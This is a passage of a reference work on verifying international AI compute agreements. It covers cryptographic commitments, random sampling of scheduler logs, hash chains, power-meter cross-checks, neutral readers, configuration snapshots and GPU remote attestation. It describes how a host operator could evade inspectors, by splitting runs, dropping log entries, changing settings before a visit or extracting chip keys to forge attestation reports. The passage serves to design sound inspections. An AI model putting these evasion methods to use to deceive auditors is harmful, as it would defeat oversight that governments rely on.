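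An operator could also prove something about a file without showing the file to the inspector, for example that a job used fewer than 5,000 chips. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains how such **zero-knowledge proofs** work. The operator writes the computation as a set of equations, commits to all the intermediate values, and convinces the inspector that those values satisfy every equation without revealing them. This is manageable for a short settings file, but a training run would require an enormous number of equations. The proof also shows only that the statement is true of the committed file, so an operator that committed to a false file could prove false things about its cluster.

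### Whether SHA-256 is still safe

SHA-256 dates from 2001, and nobody has found a collision in the full 64-step function. Researchers measure progress by attacking versions with fewer steps, and 2026 was an unusually productive year for these attacks.

| Attack in 2026 | Steps out of 64 | Can anyone carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Two files with the same hash (collision) | 35 | Yes |
| Two files with the same hash (collision) | 37 | No, it exists only on paper |
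| A file that fits a given hash (preimage) | 20 | Yes |

*Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) went six steps beyond a record that had stood since 2013. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) then raised the record for practical collision attacks from 31 steps to 35. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) covers finding an input that matches a given hash. In theory, attacks of that kind reach 45 steps, but they need more computation than anyone could carry out.

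The remaining margin against collisions is therefore 27 steps, down from 33 a year earlier. That is still wide, because each extra step tends to be much harder to break than the last. In October the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda recommended the family that includes SHA-256 in a guide for developers, calling it "still fine" (Valsorda (2026), in *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers*).

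After the guide came out, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI made a more worrying announcement. They said on 5 December that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), NIST, the American standards agency, had not named them either in its statement two days earlier.

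The available clues suggest that hash functions are not affected. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, told organisations on 2 December to look for certain older methods of exchanging keys and signing data. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much web traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. One of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, can be built on SHA-256, so a serious break of SHA-256 would probably have affected it.

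That is only partly reassuring, because SLH-DSA was designed to survive collisions, and a collision is what a dishonest host would need. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) gives another reason for optimism. An Anthropic model searched for attacks on the encryption standard AES in July and got through only 7 of its 10 rounds. But AES is a cipher rather than a hash function, and the companies have stronger models now.

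The December announcement affects signatures on hashes more than the hashes themselves. Many digital signatures use the 256-bit curves that Valsorda suspects are vulnerable, so an agreement should require a post-quantum signature scheme. For a single file, an ink signature is enough, because the hash's 64 characters fit on one line of the preliminary findings.

An agreement can also prepare for a future break of SHA-256 by having the two sides record a second commitment made with SHA-3, a standard with a different internal design. This adds only 32 bytes. A host would then need a pair of files that collided under both functions to substitute one for the other. Even with SHA-256 alone, older records would remain fairly reliable, because a host must prepare a colliding pair before the inspection. A method discovered in 2030 would not help a host that had committed to an ordinary file in 2027.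 If a break did occur, inspectors could open the container at their next visit, check the file against the old commitment and record a new one.

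## Log excerpts and configuration snapshots

A hash can show whether a log has been changed without revealing its contents, but inspectors must read some of the entries to check a declaration. A large data centre's logs can run to millions of lines, so inspectors will read only an excerpt, and whoever picks it largely determines what they find. A configuration snapshot is usually short enough to read in full, but it records the settings at only one moment, and the machines may have used different ones at other times.

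### What the logs record

| Log | What an entry contains | What inspectors could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | A job's user, account, name, servers, start and end times, and the command that launched it | Whether the operator declared every large job |
| Access log | Who logged in to a machine or opened a file, and when | Whether someone copied or deleted a file before the inspection |
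| Training log | The step number, the model's error at that step (the loss), and when the program saved the weights | Whether a job trained a model, and whether it continued an earlier run |

The first kind is the most useful for checking a declaration. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual page for the command that prints Slurm's job records, lists more than 100 fields, including the energy a job consumed. The energy figure is reliable only if the job had its servers to itself. Slurm keeps a copy of a job's launch script only if the operator turned that option on.

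The command's defaults can mislead inspectors even when the host is honest. Without a start date, it covers only one cluster and the period since midnight. If several records share a job number, it shows only the latest. An employee who ran the standard command at 9 a.m. would print nine hours of records from one cluster. Inspectors should specify the dates and ask for all users, all clusters and duplicate records.

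Old job records may no longer exist. SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf* lets an operator set Slurm to delete them after a chosen period, as short as 12 hours. By default Slurm keeps them for ever, but if the operator turns deletion on, it doesn't archive them first unless archiving is also turned on. Totals for each account can outlast the individual records, so inspectors could still see that an account had used more computing than the surviving records show. An agreement should set a minimum retention period well before the first inspection.

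The logs may also be stored in another country. According to BIS, American chemical plants must have access to the records behind their declarations during an inspection, even if they store them off-site. An AI agreement could adopt this rule unchanged. BIS also says inspectors often ask to check electronic data against paper copies. This would rarely help at AI facilities, because operators don't print scheduler logs, but inspectors might be able to use a cloud customer's invoice instead.

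### Why the host should not choose the excerpt

If an operator ran 400 jobs last month and declared 399, it could hand over 399 genuine log entries with valid signatures and matching hashes, and no test of their authenticity would reveal the missing job.

A similar question arose in an American copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. The plaintiffs, newspapers and other publishers, had agreed to accept a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. In October 2025 OpenAI offered instead to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The magistrate judge ordered it to produce the whole sample, because a complete analysis also needed the conversations that seemed irrelevant. She refused to reconsider in December, according to Bloomberg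 Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

OpenAI cited its users' privacy, and an AI company would raise the same objection with inspectors. A district judge upheld the order because the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting the plaintiffs' use of the data already protected users (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). An inspectorate could provide all three protections without letting the host filter the entries.

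### Drawing hours at random

Inspectors can avoid the problem by choosing the excerpt by lot. They could examine a month of scheduler records like this:

1. The host freezes a copy of the month's log, and both sides record its hash.
2. The two sides draw hours of the month at random, for example by rolling dice together.
3. For each drawn hour, the host prints every job that was running on any machine.
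4. The inspectors compare the jobs with the declaration and ask about any that are missing from it.

The host has to freeze the log before it learns which hours will be examined. Otherwise, it would need to alter only those hours to hide something.

If an undeclared run occupies a fraction *f* of the hours, one drawn hour misses it with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that at least one of *n* drawn hours catches it is about

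P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

A 30-day month has 720 hours. A run that lasts 36 of them has *f* = 0.05, and for 45 drawn hours the formula gives 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90%. The exact figure is 1 − C(684, 45)/C(720, 45), or about 91%, because the inspectors never draw the same hour twice. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b hours out of a.

| Length of the undeclared run | 10 hours drawn | 45 hours drawn | 90 hours drawn |
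|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 8% | 32% | 55% |
| 36 hours | 40% | 91% | 99% |
| 144 hours | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The method works well for the long runs that would matter most to an AI agreement, and poorly for short experiments. Rearranging the formula gives n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f), the number of draws needed for a detection probability of P. Catching the 36-hour run with 95% confidence requires sampling about 59 hours.

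Sampling separate hours is much better than sampling whole days. If the inspectors drew 2 of the month's 30 days, they would read 48 hours of records, slightly more than before. But a continuous 36-hour run falls on only two or three days, so they would have less than a 20% chance of catching it.

Each drawn hour must also cover the entire site. If the inspectors instead drew single server-hours, a run that used a tenth of the servers for 36 hours would make up 0.5% of the server-hours they could draw, and 45 draws would have about a 20% chance of catching it.

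The random draw also protects the host. If inspectors could name any hour, they might choose hours when a particular customer was working. With a draw, they see that customer's jobs only by chance. They may still have a good reason to ask for a specific hour, such as a sudden rise in the site's power use, but they should have to state that reason.

### Random selective access at chemical sites

Similarly, managed access in a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention can include "random selective access", in which the inspectors select a given percentage or number of buildings to inspect. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, extends the same principle to the inside and contents of sensitive buildings.

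Despite the method's name, inspectors can choose buildings by judgement instead of by lottery, because the buildings are "of their choice". They can pick one with unusual ventilation, for example. Judgement is less useful for choosing hours from a log, because the hours look alike until someone has read it.

Under the Convention, random selection helps the host protect its secrets by limiting how much inspectors see. For logs, random selection would be the inspectors' main way of searching, and the number of draws would matter more. An agreement should therefore fix that number, or a minimum chance of detection, in advance rather than let the host propose it at the site.

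A host could empty a building before the inspectors chose it, but the inspectors can monitor the exits and photograph the traffic in the meantime. Freezing and hashing the log before the draw has a similar effect. The more serious difference is that inspectors can count the buildings themselves, but they have no independent knowledge of how many jobs ran in each of the 720 hours of a 30-day month.

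### What the sampling formula assumes

The 91% figure holds only if the log is complete, because the formula measures the risk of overlooking an entry that exists. If the operator ran the job outside the scheduler or deleted its entry before freezing the log, the inspectors could read all 720 hours and find nothing.

It also assumes that inspectors would recognise the run when they saw it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that an operator can split a large run into smaller jobs and declare them as unrelated. The inspectors would find each job in the declaration and not investigate further.

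### Checking that the log is complete

Many systems protect logs with a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. Changing an old entry breaks every later link. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, uses this method and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The chain can't recover entries that never reached the log.

An operator can also delete the most recent entries from a hash chain without breaking it. *BioFirewall* (2026) notes that the shortened chain is still valid. A verifier therefore needs the latest hash and the number of entries from someone other than the operator. An inspectorate could collect these two values every week. They fit on one line and reveal almost nothing except how busy the site is.

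Logs alone cannot prove that an operator recorded every job. Suppose one data centre ran only what it logged, and another ran the same jobs plus a secret one that it left out. Their logs would be identical, so no method that relies on the logs alone could tell the two apart. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a version of this and concludes that inspectors need a second record, written by someone the audited party does not control. It also cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the log that an agent's own software kept detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

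Zhao's three possible verdicts would suit inspectors. A single genuine log entry for an undeclared run contradicts the declaration. A clean sample supports the declaration only if a second record shows that the log is complete. Otherwise the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor should name the missing record, because that helps the next team more than a general expression of doubt.

At a data centre, the second record could be a power meter that the inspectors control. Suppose the operator leaves a 36-hour run on 2,048 H100 chips out of its log, which lists the chips as idle. At full power, the chips would draw about 1.4 MW (0.7 kW each), excluding the rest of their servers, which is much more than idle chips draw. If the inspectors compare the log with the meter for the same 45 random hours, they have the same 91% chance of drawing an hour in which the two disagree. The meter must have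 been running all month, because one installed on the day of the inspection would have no readings from the weeks before.

Inspectors can also total the chip activity for the whole month, a method that researchers call compute accounting. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the total time that chips were active with the time that the declared work should have taken. Inspectors would estimate the second figure by dividing the number of operations in the declared work by the number a chip can perform in an hour at the share of its top speed that real programs reach.

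Chips can run at anywhere from below 1% to about 90% of their top speed, so inspectors can only roughly estimate how many chip-hours a declared run used. Suppose the run needed 3.6 × 10^24 operations on chips that can perform 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. If inspectors assume that the chips worked at 50% of top speed, the run accounts for 2 million chip-hours. An honest operator with slow code might have reached only 40% and used 2.5 million, and would then have to explain the extra 500,000.

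Compute accounting is also a poor way to find short runs. The hidden run on 2,048 chips used about 74,000 chip-hours, or 2.5% of the monthly capacity of a site with 4,096 chips. An error of a few percent in the assumed speed would hide it. The hourly comparison with the meter is better for short runs, while the monthly total helps catch an operator that hides many small jobs.

At cloud companies, bills could also serve as a second record. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests adding up each customer's computing from the allocation logs and comparing the total with the chip-hours billed. The customer has its own copy of the bill, so a provider would need the customer's help to falsify it. This check isn't available when a company trains its own models on its own chips, because there are no bills.

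Two newer proposals would measure the work itself. Cankaya and colleagues offer their hashes of a cluster's traffic as evidence of computing, independent of the operator's log. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a method that compares the electrical current a chip draws with recordings of declared work and raises an alarm when the chip appears to be doing something undeclared. The experiments used one small model, with 168 million parameters, on one chip. Large training runs use thousands of chips, so the method is not yet ready for inspections.

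### A dispute over blacked-out fields

Even if both sides accept the draw, they are likely to argue about what the host may black out. A scheduler entry can include the customer's name, and the command that launched the job may reveal the model's size, training data and learning rate. Almost every entry therefore contains something the host would like to hide.

In a hypothetical agreement, operators need approval for any training run of more than 1 million chip-hours. The inspectors draw 45 hours at a cloud company and find two jobs that used the same servers, one after the other. The host has blacked out two columns:

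| Job | Customer | Chips | Hours | Launch command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ███ | 2,048 | 400 | ███ |
| 2 | ███ | 2,048 | 300 | ███ |

Job 1 used 819,200 chip-hours and job 2 used 614,400, so neither needed approval. If they were one training run in two parts, the total would be about 1.43 million chip-hours.

The inspectors state what they need to know, such as whether job 2 started from the weights that job 1 saved. The answer should be in job 2's launch command or in a settings file that the command names. The inspectors don't need the model's name or its training data, and a request for the uncensored log would invite a refusal.

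**The host offers a substitute.** It replaces the customers' names with codes, which show that both jobs belonged to customer C. In place of the launch command, it offers the first loss figure from job 2's training log. An untrained language model that chooses among 100,000 word fragments starts with a loss of about 11.5, the natural logarithm of 100,000. Job 2 started at 2.1, so it began with a model that someone had already trained. That could be the model from job 1, but it could also be an open model that customer C downloaded.

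A neutral reader goes into a room at the site with a host employee, reads the original command and settings file, and answers one written question: "Did job 2 load weights that job 1 saved?" The possible answers are yes, no and cannot tell. The reader takes no notes out of the room, and both sides sign the answer.

The Convention has one similar provision. In exceptional cases, a host in a challenge inspection may admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of a site. These inspectors remain on the team and can tell colleagues what they saw, whereas the neutral reader would report only one word. The Convention also bars nationals of the accusing and accused states from the team, and an AI agreement could apply the same rule to readers. The two sides should agree on a list of readers before any inspection, because neither will accept the other's candidate during a dispute.

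**Any remaining disagreement goes into the report.** If the reader answers "cannot tell" because the command refers to a weights file that customer C has since deleted, the report should include the inspectors' question, the host's substitute, the reader's answer and each side's explanation. OPCW inspectors already report unresolved questions about objects this way. Headquarters could ask customer C's government for the file, or note that the customer's next large job deserves attention.

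A neutral reader can make mistakes or take a bribe, and nobody else will have seen the document. The host should keep the original in a jointly sealed container so a second reader can check it if the first answer is challenged. The reader can also serve as the independent person that a sealed envelope needs, at least for questions with short answers.

The host can make blacked-out entries easier to trust by hashing each field separately, with its own salt, in a Merkle tree. It can then hide the launch command while still proving that the rest of the entry is unchanged, and reveal the command later if it has to. *Agent Flight Recorder* does something similar for whole events, encrypting them by default and letting the operator disclose them one at a time.

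The host should never be allowed to hide the start time, the end time or the number of chips, because inspectors need all three to compare the log with the meter.

After the inspection, the team should return excerpts that raised no questions, much as OPCW inspectors must return or destroy unrelated confidential information.

### A proposed rule for log excerpts

This wording is the reference's own proposal and has no basis in an existing treaty:

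The host must keep its scheduler, access and training logs for an agreed period. At the start of an inspection, it must freeze a copy of the logs that the inspection team requests, and both sides must record the hash. The two sides then draw at random the number of hours set by the agreement, and the host must show every entry for those hours. The host may black out any field except times, servers and numbers of chips, but it may not remove an entry. If the inspection team states why it needs a hidden field, the host must offer a substitute. If the team reasonably finds the substitute insufficient, a neutral reader from an agreed list must read the original on site and answer a written question. The team must report any question that remains open, with the host's explanation. It may not treat a log as complete until it has compared the log with a record that the host does not control.

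### What a configuration snapshot captures

A configuration snapshot can include settings such as the list of machines the scheduler controls, the version of the software that runs the chips, how long logs are kept, and the speed limits on links between servers. Inspectors can read most of these in a few minutes, much less time than a log would take.

A host can change a configuration setting in seconds, much faster than it could reconnect a blanked-off pipe that a chemical inspector has photographed. If an agreement limits the speed of connections between racks, a host with notice of an inspection could set the limit the night before and remove it after the team leaves. The snapshot would be accurate, but it would reveal almost nothing about the rest of the year.

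Inspectors should therefore ask for old snapshots as well as new ones. Many operators keep their settings in a version control system, which saves each change with its date and author. If inspectors record the hash of the full history at each visit, the host cannot later rewrite that history without being detected. Inspectors can also pick past moments at random, as with log entries, and ask which settings applied then. By the same formula, if the host had lifted the speed limit for 5% of the month, 45 draws would catch it about nine times in ten. But the history shows only changes made through the version control system.

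A machine may not be using the settings saved in its configuration file. Slurm's database program, for example, reads its settings file when it starts, so an edit has no effect until someone restarts the program or signals it to read the file again. An employee could edit the file just before showing it to inspectors and never restart the program. An honest host could cause the same mismatch by forgetting to restart it. Inspectors should have the running program print the settings it is using, then compare them with the file.

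Even the correct settings show only what a system could do. In one of Zhao's worked examples, an agent's configuration allows it to email anyone and includes an approval step. Only the records from March can show whether a person approved the emails it sent that month. Similarly, inspectors who know the speed limit between racks still need the logs and power readings to tell whether the chips trained a model together.

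NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* would be a useful model for the format. It lists the components of a protected system, the party responsible for each and, for some settings, the command that confirms the value. Staff following it read the driver version from inside a running virtual machine, for example, rather than from a planning document. An inspector with such a list could choose five lines at random and ask an employee to run the commands.

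### How remote attestation works

Some hardware can report on its own software, which is more reliable than asking the host to print its settings. In **remote attestation**, a chip signs a measurement of the software it loaded, so that someone elsewhere can check it. The measurement is usually a hash. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes the process for NVIDIA's AI chips, which works roughly like this:

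1. NVIDIA builds a secret into each chip during manufacture. The chip combines it with measurements of its firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware, to produce a signing key. Different firmware would produce a different key.
2. The person checking sends the chip a new random number. The chip's report has to include that number, which stops the host from replaying an old report.
3. The checker verifies a chain of five certificates, which leads from the chip's signing key to NVIDIA.
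4. The chip signs a report with measurements of its firmware and its driver, the program through which the computer controls it.
5. The checker compares each measurement with a list of approved values.

Attestation produces a short result. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, it includes the driver and firmware versions and whether the measurements match. Inspectors could take this result off site without learning anything about the model on the chip, so attestation reveals less than a screenshot.

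NVIDIA's *Attestation Examples* covers its Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and Blackwell chips, singly and in groups. The server's main processor needs its own check, so for a machine with an Intel processor, Intel and NVIDIA each run a verifier.

Attestation is usually part of a wider protection called confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chips work on it. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much this slows a server with eight B200 chips. Running a well-configured model for users became about 1–3% slower, and training 10–13% slower. For a company training on 4,096 chips, a similar slowdown would be like losing 410 to 530 of them. The slowdown in large runs might be greater or smaller, because the tests did not cover traffic between servers. The two researchers work for a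 confidential computing company, and they did not measure the overhead of attestation itself.

### What attestation does not prove

NVIDIA describes attestation as independent confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". The last claim overstates what attestation can verify, because an operator can deliberately run a forbidden training job on a chip with an approved driver.

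The measurements also come mainly from when the software loads. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists the startup program, the hardware and firmware configuration, and other events from the boot process. A program that loaded correctly can still behave differently later, because of a flaw or because its operator gives it different instructions.

A signed measurement covers ordinary settings only if the operator builds them into the measured software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this for a system that helps judge grant applications. The measurement would show that the approved model, marking criteria and prompt were loaded. An AI agreement could require operators to build a few important settings, such as the network speed limit between racks, into the measured software. The host would then have to restart the system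 with new software to change the limit, and the next report would show the change.

Attestation also depends on the chip's manufacturer. NVIDIA runs the central repository of approved values and issues the certificates. The Chinese government might reasonably doubt an American company's assurance about chips in an American data centre, and the United States would have the same doubt about Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges of relying on features built into chips, and expect such methods to be possible to evade until researchers make substantial progress.

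The host also physically holds the chips, often for years. If it extracted a chip's key, it could sign false reports, just as someone who extracted the key from a signing camera could sign false pictures. Asad and Grunseid assumed the system was secure and tested only its speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an earlier framework for AI audits whose highest level combines short-notice inspections, hardware attestation and destructive tests of sample chips. The framework describes this level as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

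Each attestation report covers only the chip that produced it, so a host could obtain valid reports from 4,096 chips while another 1,024 ran something else. Inspectors should choose servers on the data centre floor, supply the random numbers themselves, and check that the number of different chips reporting matches their physical count. They also need a way to confirm that each report comes from the server in front of them, for example by disconnecting it from the network during the test. Attestation is already a good check on software versions in routine inspections, where the main risk is an honest mistake or a careless shortcut, but it is much weaker evidence if a government has decided to cheat.

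### Why network settings should stay on site

Network settings describe how the machines connect to each other and to the outside world. They include addresses, firewall rules, the routes administrators use to log in remotely, and sometimes passwords. The settings file for Slurm's database also contains a password, and SchedMD warns operators to protect the file from unauthorised access.

A leaked network configuration could help an intruder reach everything on an AI developer's network, including the weights of unreleased models, whereas a leaked recipe reveals how a chemical company makes one product. The host can change passwords in an afternoon, but rearranging a large network takes much longer, so a stolen copy might remain useful for months. Holding the network plans of every major AI developer would also make the inspectorate an attractive target, even if it classified the files as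 highly confidential.

Inspectors rarely need the whole file, and for most questions about a network there is a substitute:

| What inspectors want to know | What the host can do instead of releasing the file |
|---|---|
| Can the racks in two halls train a model together? | Run a speed test between two servers that the inspectors choose |
| Does the site obey the limit on connection speeds? | Show the relevant lines on a screen, with addresses covered, and run the same test |
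| Do the switches run approved software? | Provide attestation reports from the switches |
| Has anyone changed the settings since the last visit? | Compute the file's salted hash again and compare it with the recorded one |

The speed test is the strongest of these because it measures the running network. But the host could slow down the network for the test, so inspectors should choose the servers and the time without warning, and repeat the test on another day if they can.

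Attestation of network equipment works much as it does for AI chips, and NVIDIA again supplies the values that a device's report is compared against. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that attestation gives added assurance that a device has the expected software and has not been misconfigured. An approved switch can still carry traffic that an agreement forbids, so its report could not replace the speed test.

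If the inspectors still need to see the file itself, they can send in the neutral reader. The file should then go into the sealed container with its salt, and the inspectors should leave with only the hash and the reader's answer.

### A proposed rule for configuration snapshots

No treaty contains the following rule, which is this reference's own suggestion:

The inspection team may request specific settings from specific times, including past times drawn at random. The host must show the saved settings. For current settings, it must also have the running system print the settings in use while the inspectors watch. Both sides must record the time and any difference between the saved settings and those in use. If the hardware supports remote attestation, the host must provide a signed report from each server the inspectors choose, generated with a random number they supply. The host may remove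 passwords and keys before showing a file. Network settings must stay on site, and the host must answer questions about them through a test, a partial view or a neutral reader. The inspection team may not treat a snapshot as evidence of what a system did at any other time.
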